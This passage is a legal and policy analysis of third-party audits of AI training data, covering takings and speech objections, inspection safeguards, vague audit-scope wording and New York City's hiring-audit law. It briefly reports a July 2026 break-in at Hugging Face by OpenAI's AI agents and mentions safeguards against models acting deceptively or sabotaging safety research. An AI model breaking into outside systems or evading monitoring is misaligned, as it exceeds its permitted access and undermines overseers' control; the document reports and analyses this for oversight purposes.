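The date also matters for AB 2013, which the governor signed in September 2024 but which covers systems released since January 2022. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactive coverage could strengthen a takings claim. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the signature and Grok-3 and Grok-4 after it, so its argument that the law upset its expectations is stronger for the older models. California could answer, as in the first row of the table, that ordinary trade-secret law was not a promise that the government would never disclose the data. xAI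 could reply that it has handed over nothing, whereas Monsanto chose to hand over its data in return for permission to sell.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is closer to xAI's situation. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish them if that could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked the law as a taking. According to the lead opinion, a state that wants to destroy valuable trade secrets must show "more than a possible beneficial effect". This is a good precedent for a company facing publication of its full manifest, because the proportions of a dataset resemble a recipe. It is weaker against AB 2013, because OpenAI apparently thinks it can comply in fewer than 300 words. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts such summaries,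 xAI would have to show that its own summary had to reveal more.

In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the manufacturers' takings claim, reasoning that companies in a "highly regulated" industry can't reasonably expect to keep such information secret. The drug industry wants the Supreme Court to reject that rule, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). Few people would have called AI highly regulated when xAI began work in 2023, but the description fits better with each new AI law. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, each law would make the next takings claim harder to win.

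### Sharing a secret with an auditor

Unlike AB 2013, which makes companies publish information, an audit law usually makes them show it to a few people who must keep it confidential. This greatly weakens the property objection. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court explained that a trade secret survives when its owner reveals it in confidence to someone with a duty not to use or disclose it. Companies routinely rely on this rule. xAI's engineers know what is in its datasets, but the information is still secret because they have signed agreements and not all of them can see everything. An auditor could accept the same terms.

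xAI's own evidence supports the point. To show that training data deserves protection, xAI cited a September 2024 order from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit brought by authors. That order controlled how the authors' lawyers could inspect OpenAI's training data. If OpenAI could show its data to the people suing it and keep its trade secrets, a company can probably show them to an auditor it has hired.

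On the *Monsanto* test, a confidential audit should cause little economic harm unless someone leaks the files. The Illinois audit would also upset fewer expectations than AB 2013 did, because developers learned of it in July 2026, 18 months before it starts. A company could still object over data it collected before it learned of the audit. If a state receives files under a guarantee of confidentiality and a later legislature publishes them, the state would have to pay compensation, judging by the second row of the table.

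One version of the takings argument applies even if nothing is published. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that taking away the owner's right to keep people out was itself a taking, however small the economic harm. xAI relies on the case, and a developer could argue that an auditor's legal right to enter its offices or search its servers is also a taking. But the Court also said that health and safety inspections, and access that the government requires in return for a licence or similar benefit, generally don't count as takings. An audit for catastrophic risk looks more like a safety inspection than a union visit, especially when the company chooses the auditor.

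The speech objection is also weaker against private audits. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, the first kind generally faced strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial. Answering an auditor's questions in private seems closer to reporting to the government. However, xAI's Supreme Court brief claims a right to stay silent about how the company trains its models, and a right that broad could cover an auditor's questions too. Illinois also requires developers to publish a redacted audit report, and a company could challenge that requirement even if it accepted the audit itself.

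Redactions would help with both objections. xAI complained that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential. Sokhansanj contrasts this with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and calls that provision a safety valve. But the public can't check whether a redaction really hides a trade secret, which is a good reason to let the auditor see the unredacted text and judge.

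Keeping disclosures confidential does not answer the vagueness objection, because a company that can't tell what the law requires it to hand over has the same difficulty whether the recipient is an auditor or the public.

### How copyright suits handle inspection

Copyright litigation is the best existing model for showing training data to outsiders, because the people inspecting the data are the company's opponents. Under the *Tremblay* order, the plaintiffs' representatives could examine OpenAI's data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. Visitors had to show identification, sign a log and agree to confidentiality, and they couldn't bring phones or cameras. They could take notes and copy them onto another device at the end of the day, but they couldn't copy the training data.

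Courts have developed rules for inspecting confidential software source code. The model order for highly sensitive cases in the Northern District of California, where many technology companies are based, keeps the code on an offline computer in a locked room and lets the other side request paper copies of limited portions. Paper copies would help an auditor of Heron, who might need to keep the three or four documents that prove a filter failed.

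In *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data on virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software. The virtual machines gave them more computing power than a reading room with one laptop would have. An auditor with a right to search a corpus could work the same way.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs the auditor |
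|---|---|---|
| Reading room with an offline computer | Remote theft and copying in bulk | Use of the auditor's own tools, unless the company installs them |
| Notes but no copies | Text leaving the building | A way to show somebody else the evidence behind a finding |
| Searches on the company's machines | Browsing through unrelated secrets | Secrecy about what the auditor is looking for |
| Limits on work for rivals | Know-how passing from one company to another | Experience of how other companies work |

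These rules still allow inspection but slow it down. An auditor in a reading room who spent one minute on each of 10,000 randomly chosen documents from Heron's corpus would need 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

### What developers fear

A developer can sue an auditor for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but a lawsuit can't make the information secret again. Breaches happen even in established professions, at firms far larger and older than any of today's AI auditors. In 2023 Australians learned that a partner at the accounting firm PwC had advised the government on new tax rules for multinational companies under confidentiality agreements, and had shared the plans with colleagues. The firm used them to seek business from the companies the rules were meant to catch.

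A harder problem is that auditors can reveal trade secrets without meaning to. An auditor who learns at one company that a particular mixture of code and scientific papers worked well can't forget it when advising another, and a ban on copying documents doesn't prevent this. It may even be impossible to prove that the advice came from the first company, since the second could have found the same mixture through its own experiments.

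Courts deal with this partly by restricting who may see the material. Under the Northern District's model order, a party's expert can't be a past or current employee of the other side's competitors. Before seeing the most sensitive material, the expert must also disclose who has paid for their work over the previous five years, and the other side can object. If AI audit rules copied the ban on former employees, they would exclude many of the people who know how to do the audits.

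A narrower rule seems better. It could let auditors inspect several developers but bar them for a year or two from advising any developer on how to train its models. Developers would have less to fear from sharing their data, and auditors could still compare practices across companies. The same model order similarly bars people who see certain secrets from working on related patent applications for two years. Auditors would lose some consulting income, so some firms would probably refuse the work.

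### What auditors fear

Auditors, by contrast, worry that a company will cite its secrets to make the inspection useless. Inspections can go wrong even under a court's supervision, as happened in the *New York Times* case. In November 2024 lawyers for the *Times* and the *Daily News* told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one of the virtual machines. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours on the searches. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer tell from it where their clients' articles had been used. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence and blamed a change in settings that the plaintiffs had requested. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but they still had to redo the work.

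The two sides later fought over who should choose the evidence. The newspapers wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The conversations were usage records, not training data, but an auditor could easily face a similar dispute. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. In late 2025 the court ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A company that runs the search and decides what counts as a match controls what the other side can find. Under such an arrangement, an auditor of Heron would receive only the virology papers that the company's filter had recognised as dangerous, when the purpose of the audit was to find the ones it missed.

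A company could also comply fully with an access clause and still defeat the audit. It could offer one computer for two days a week, forbid the auditor's software on security grounds, and take two weeks to approve each search. Each restriction might have a plausible justification, and because the Illinois Act doesn't require security protocols to be reasonable, an auditor would have trouble showing that any one of them broke the law.

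In a copyright suit, a party that feels cheated can write to the judge, who can order the company to restore the data, change the rules or pay costs. No judge supervises an Illinois audit. Unless the contract names an arbitrator, an auditor who thinks a restriction is unreasonable can accept it, describe it in the report or resign. A developer who thinks an auditor is searching for problems without a specific reason can refuse the request and wait to see whether the attorney general objects. Contracts could provide similar oversight by naming a neutral expert, bound by the same secrecy rules, to review the disputed material and decide within a few days.

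## Vague scope wording and the disputes it causes

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act bill describe an audit's scope in phrases such as "reasonably necessary" and "substantially complied", so a developer and an auditor can disagree about what the audit covers even when both act in good faith. Neither text names anyone to settle a disagreement about access during the audit. The developer therefore decides first, because it holds the records, and a court might decide much later if an attorney general sues.

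### "Reasonably necessary"

The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to materials "reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations". A developer will probably stress "necessary" and withhold anything the auditor could do without or learn from a less sensitive document. The auditor will stress "reasonably" and ask for whatever a careful professional would want to read before signing the report. It can also point out that its obligations include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which requires more than a few policy documents.

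Suppose the developer of Heron, an invented model with 20 billion training documents, writes in its framework, "We filter hazardous biology material out of all our training data." The auditor asks for the filter's logs, a sample of the rejected documents, and a copy of the whole corpus.

The logs are reasonably necessary on either reading. The developer promised to filter all its data, and the logs are the most direct evidence that it did. If Heron's manifest lists 100 datasets and the logs cover 99, the auditor has found a deviation. The developer may worry that the logs reveal the filter's keywords and cut-off scores, but it can hide those columns and still show which datasets the filter processed.

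Whether the auditor should see the rejected documents is less clear-cut. They show whether the filter removed the right kind of text. If most of them were recipes and gardening advice, the developer wasn't usefully filtering hazardous biology. A random sample of 300 is enough. If 270 are hazardous, the true share is about 90%, give or take three or four percentage points. But these documents are the most dangerous text the company holds, and they can't reveal any paper that the filter missed. The auditor should read the 300 documents on the developer's premises, and should also have asked for a sample of the scientific articles that got through the filter. That second sample is safer to share and is more direct evidence of whether the developer kept its promise.

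A copy of the corpus is not reasonably necessary, because the promise concerns biology, the corpus also contains users' conversations and licensed books, and the auditor can run searches on the developer's machines. If the samples turned up several papers on enhancing viruses, the auditor would need to search the entire corpus to find out how many more there were, but still wouldn't need to take a copy away. Since what is necessary depends on what the auditor has already found, a developer shouldn't treat the first list of requests as final.

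Now suppose a rival company has the same data and the same filter, with the same gap in its logs, but its framework never mentions data. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including mitigations, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but not training data. The auditor could argue that a data filter is a mitigation, or one of the internal controls that the report must assess. The rival would reply that it never relied on the filter to reduce catastrophic risk, and that the report must assess only the controls that carry out the framework. Unless the rival had made a public claim about its filter, it would probably win and get a clean report, while Heron's developer would have to publish a deviation.

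Heron's developer could avoid that next year by deleting the sentence. The Act lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't specify the period an audit covers, so the parties could argue about which version applies. They could have a similar argument over the first audit. The duty to follow a framework starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as the audit requirement, but Heron's developer filtered the data in 2026. The developer would say it couldn't breach a duty that didn't exist yet. The auditor would answer that the framework has to apply to all the company's frontier models, including those it trained earlier. The developer's argument against a penalty seems stronger, but the report should probably still mention the gap.

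### "Compliance with" a framework the developer wrote

An auditor has to interpret a developer's framework from its wording alone. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time at a launch rated a model's cybersecurity capability "High". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the rating as "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken California's frontier law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and the group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release.

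OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account, reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust way to assess that ability.

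An auditor in this position would have to choose a reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule makes sense for frameworks, since only the developer could have made the wording clearer. But a harsh version of the rule would punish companies for writing detailed frameworks. A fairer version would accept a developer's clarification only for models released after the clarification was published. OpenAI would not have benefited, because it published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model.

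In Illinois the auditor would give an opinion on such a dispute, the Attorney General could sue over it, and a court would decide. The Act exempts reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance, but it has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore avoid a penalty for its statements but still be penalized for not following the framework.

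### "Substantially complied"

Both the Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit end with a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied". Suppose the dataset missing from Heron's filter logs is the one with 10 million scientific articles. The filter still processed 99.95% of the documents, so the developer would call that substantial compliance. The auditor would answer that the filter failed where it mattered most, because the missing dataset was the most likely place for papers on enhancing viruses. The auditor has the better argument. The promise was meant to keep out dangerous material, and the number of documents processed is a poor measure of whether the filter did that.

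The auditor decides this point because it writes the report. It could also compromise by finding substantial compliance and listing the missing dataset as a "material deviation", which the Act requires it to describe and explain. The developer then writes the public summary of the findings, and would presumably put the finding of compliance first.

A favourable audit report doesn't bind the Attorney General. The Illinois penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with" its framework, without the word "substantially", and bases the amount on the violation's severity. So a developer could pass its audit and still face a lawsuit over the same missing dataset, although probably for a smaller penalty.

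### "Substantial modification"

A developer must publish a new report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and the auditor checks that it did. In Illinois the developer decides what counts as substantial, because its framework has to describe how it makes that determination. Suppose Heron's developer sets the threshold at further training worth 5% of the original compute, then updates Heron twice a month with 0.5% each time. After a year Heron has had 12% more training, but no single update has required a new report. An auditor would want to measure the change since the last published report. The developer would answer that it followed its own test, and under the Illinois text it would probably be right.

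The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts a change in how a model is deployed as substantial only if the change "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would normally judge whether an assessment was necessary, so a company that skipped one could say that the change hadn't needed it. The new Under Secretary would have to write criteria that could fix this, for example by requiring a short set of tests after every update.

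### Redactions "necessary" to protect secrets

Suppose the auditor tests Heron's filter and reports that it misses 13% of dangerous papers. Illinois lets the developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer might redact the 13%, arguing that rivals and attackers could use it to judge how good the filter is. The auditor would reply that a single percentage doesn't show anyone how to cause harm, and that this is the finding the public most needs. The auditor is right about the percentage. The developer would have a much better case for redacting a list of the kinds of paper that got through, because the list would help someone look for that knowledge in the model.

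The federal bill would make the developer's case easier by also allowing redactions to protect a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which plainly include data filters.

In Illinois the developer decides what to redact, though it has to keep the hidden text for five years. The Attorney General receives the same redacted copy as everyone else and would probably have to sue to find out whether a redaction was justified. The federal bill's rules for IVOs, the licensed assessors of the largest companies, would give the Under Secretary 30 days to rule on a redaction that an official had challenged. The Under Secretary could also read the full report in private, which would make it much easier to judge whether the redaction was necessary.

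### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules published by the accountants' professional body. The Illinois legislators used the same phrase for AI audits, for which nobody has published equivalent rules. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clearly defined standards for an effective audit as a known obstacle in the field.

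A developer could argue that "generally accepted" means whatever AI evaluators customarily do. Evaluators have hardly ever received training data, so this reading would exclude it. An auditor would instead apply the principles of financial auditing, under which auditors collect enough evidence for each conclusion and decline to give an opinion without it. The auditor would then need the training data whenever a conclusion depends on it, even if earlier evaluators had not seen it.

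The Illinois Act lets the developer choose its auditor and the auditor choose the standard, so a developer can look for an auditor whose standard suits it. The federal bill would give the Under Secretary more control over IVOs, which could lose their licences if new technology made their approved methods obsolete.

If custom sets the standard, the first outside inquiries matter a great deal, because later developers will cite their terms.

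### The terms of OpenAI's outside inquiry

The most prominent inquiry so far followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

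Accounts differ on which dates the investigation covered. Wijk and colleagues give the scope as June 26 to July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Both may be partly right, because METR said that the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it received focused on those seven days. Either way, the investigation left out the earliest events, which OpenAI's staff dated to May, and the days after July 13, when OpenAI discovered what had happened and responded. OpenAI covered the aftermath in its own 37-page report, so the public has only the company's account of that period.

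In a September 9 letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited *The New York Times* for the charge that OpenAI had dictated the terms by allowing data on only a single week and limiting other access. The office also cited later research suggesting that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The time limit is open to criticism too. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, even if they did nothing else. They could use software to sort the transcripts, but they also had staff to interview.

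METR defended the arrangement. It thanked OpenAI for arranging conversations with staff and for sharing the models' raw written reasoning, and Forlini quotes it as saying that this "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". The investigators also stated that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI seems to have made sparing use of its broad power to redact. The investigators' report ran to 91 pages, far longer than OpenAI's own.

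The OpenAI inquiry may be a bad precedent for audits required by law, although METR is right that it was better than anything before it, and OpenAI had no legal duty to allow it. An Illinois auditor has to check compliance with a whole section of the Act, so a developer couldn't limit the auditor to seven questions. Nor could a developer redact everything non-public, since the Act allows only redactions that are necessary for certain purposes. But the Act doesn't specify the other terms, so a developer could offer six days in the office and no use of the model, and cite the OpenAI inquiry as evidence that such limits are generally accepted.

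The wording of a definition also explains why the inquiry was voluntary. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident triggered no mandatory report because California's frontier law covers only "critical safety incidents", a term it ties narrowly to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois adopted a similar definition, in which a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill would count any loss of control.

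### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An access clause that covers "personnel", like the one in the federal bill, leaves open what those people may say. On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the company's safety leadership. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissals to outside evaluators.

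Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

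The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, gave a different account. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for work, and said she couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for talking to evaluators or raising concerns. In its October 9 statement, whose text appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter had covered. OpenAI also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It agreed with the letter's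 recommendations and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never received it in writing. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who briefs investigators has to decide many times a day whether a fact is within the agreed scope. Without a written boundary, an honest employee could cross a line that the company considers clear. According to CNBC, Balesni said that his former colleagues were afraid their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside groups.

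The Illinois Act would offer such employees limited help. It bars a developer from retaliating against certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to the state, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it doesn't list the independent auditor as a recipient. Other whistleblower law may still protect staff who speak to an auditor, but an engineer shouldn't have to consult a lawyer before answering a question about a filter. A law could fix this by adding the auditor to the list, and an audit contract could partly fix it by naming the subjects that staff may discuss freely.

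### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 gives the best evidence of what happens when companies interpret an audit law for themselves. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that employers use to screen or rank job applicants. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year to measure whether the software favours a sex, race or ethnic group, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

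In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%). Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so the low numbers probably don't mean that few employers use it. But the researchers couldn't call the other employers non-compliant, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

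New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. The city agency that enforces it defined this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gave the score and the interview equal weight would fall outside the definition, so two employers could use identical software on the same applicants and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that it wasn't covered, or never used the software.

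The few audits that employers did post may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported that the least-favoured group's selection rate was more than 80% of the most-favoured group's, the threshold in a common rule of thumb for discrimination cases. Employers with worse results had good reasons to conclude that the law didn't apply to them, or to keep the audit private. Publishing a bad result could invite a federal discrimination claim, while the city's penalty could in theory reach at most $547,500 a year. The law gave the city agency no investigative powers of its own, and the study reported no known complaints when it came out.

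The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the agency's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His December 2025 newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, reported that the agency had trouble spotting violations, particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. According to AI Audits USA, the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve.

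The law was also vague about what the auditor could see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules left the auditor to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent the software, so they often can't see the vendor's training data or show it to the auditor. A frontier developer that buys training data or example answers from contractors could give an auditor the same excuse.

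The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect because a compute threshold leaves a company much less room for interpretation than "substantially assist", though developers near the line can still argue about what to count. Illinois also avoids the city's mistake of having no central register of audits. Its agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statement due from January 2027, so officials will know whom to ask if a company known to be large is missing. But they can't tell from the list whether a company has interpreted "reasonably necessary" or "substantial modification" in its own favour.

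### Ways to settle the scope

Lawmakers have at least five ways to reduce these disputes.

| Remedy | What it would settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named items in the law | Whether the auditor may see certain records at all | Goes out of date |
| Standard template for access | Exactly what the two sides agreed | Paperwork, and evasive answers |
| Agency rules | The meaning of phrases like "substantial modification" | Delay, lobbying and the risk of a narrower law |
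| Duty to report refusals | Whether readers know what the auditor didn't see | The auditor still lacks the material |
| Neutral referee | Individual disputes during the audit | Fees, time and one more person who knows the secrets |

Naming specific items in the law would have the largest effect. If the Illinois Act had listed filter logs, Heron's auditor and the rival's auditor would both get them, whatever the companies' frameworks said. The frameworks would still determine what counts as a deviation, but a company could no longer keep data from its auditor just by leaving it out of its framework.

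Goyal and colleagues point to two existing proposals that could serve as templates. One is an "audit card" that records, among other things, the level and type of access an evaluator had. The other is a classification of access that covers training data, safety information and the time allowed as well as the model itself. The developer and auditor could complete a form based on either one before work starts. Details such as six days, seven questions and a fixed period would then appear on the first page, where readers could compare them with other audits. A developer can still give an unclear answer on a form, as OpenAI did when it added a third box to a yes-or-no question in the EU's template.

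Agency rules can be more detailed than a statute and easier to update, but in New York City the agency needed two rounds of rule-making, postponed the law twice, and adopted a definition that excluded many employers. An agency that writes rules on training data will hear mostly from AI companies, because few other people know the subject well enough to comment on the details.

The easiest remedy is to require auditors to report refused access. The federal bill would require this of IVOs, but the Illinois Act does not. In a useful entry, the auditor might state that it requested 300 documents the filter had rejected, that the developer refused on security grounds, and that it therefore has no opinion on whether the filter removes the right material. This works only if the auditor is willing to write such an entry about a paying client. A law could help by forbidding the developer to redact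 the list of refusals, except for details that are themselves secret.

A referee could decide the difficult cases, such as the rejected documents. If each dispute took a week, an annual audit could absorb several, but two or three would use up most of a 20-day pre-release review. Referees would also be hard to find, because they need the same rare expertise as auditors and must be independent of both sides. Congress could let the Under Secretary decide disputes over access, as the federal bill already does for disputes over redactions, but the 30 days allowed for that procedure would be too long for a pre-release review.

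Precise lists of required records go out of date as training methods change. A list written in 2020 would probably have named the pre-training text and the fine-tuning examples, but missed the practice tasks and scoring programs of reinforcement learning, which now have a large influence on how models behave. A list written today might miss the logs of changes that AI models make to training code, or the records of methods not yet invented. Developers can also argue that anything not on the list is outside the scope, or rearrange their record-keeping so that a named document no longer exists. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission amend the AI Act's list of required documentation as technology changes.

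A list goes out of date more slowly if it names the facts the auditor needs to establish and gives the records only as examples. American lawyers already ask each other for documents "sufficient to show" a fact. An access clause could require records sufficient to show what data the developer used at every stage of training, how it filtered that data and how much computing it used, "including" manifests, filter logs, scoring programs and job logs. Under that wording, the rival with the silent framework would have to produce its filter logs. Neither company would have to hand over a copy of its corpus, because the manifest, samples and searches would be enough. The two sides could still disagree about whether the evidence is "sufficient" to prove a particular fact, but a referee with access to the records could settle that in days.
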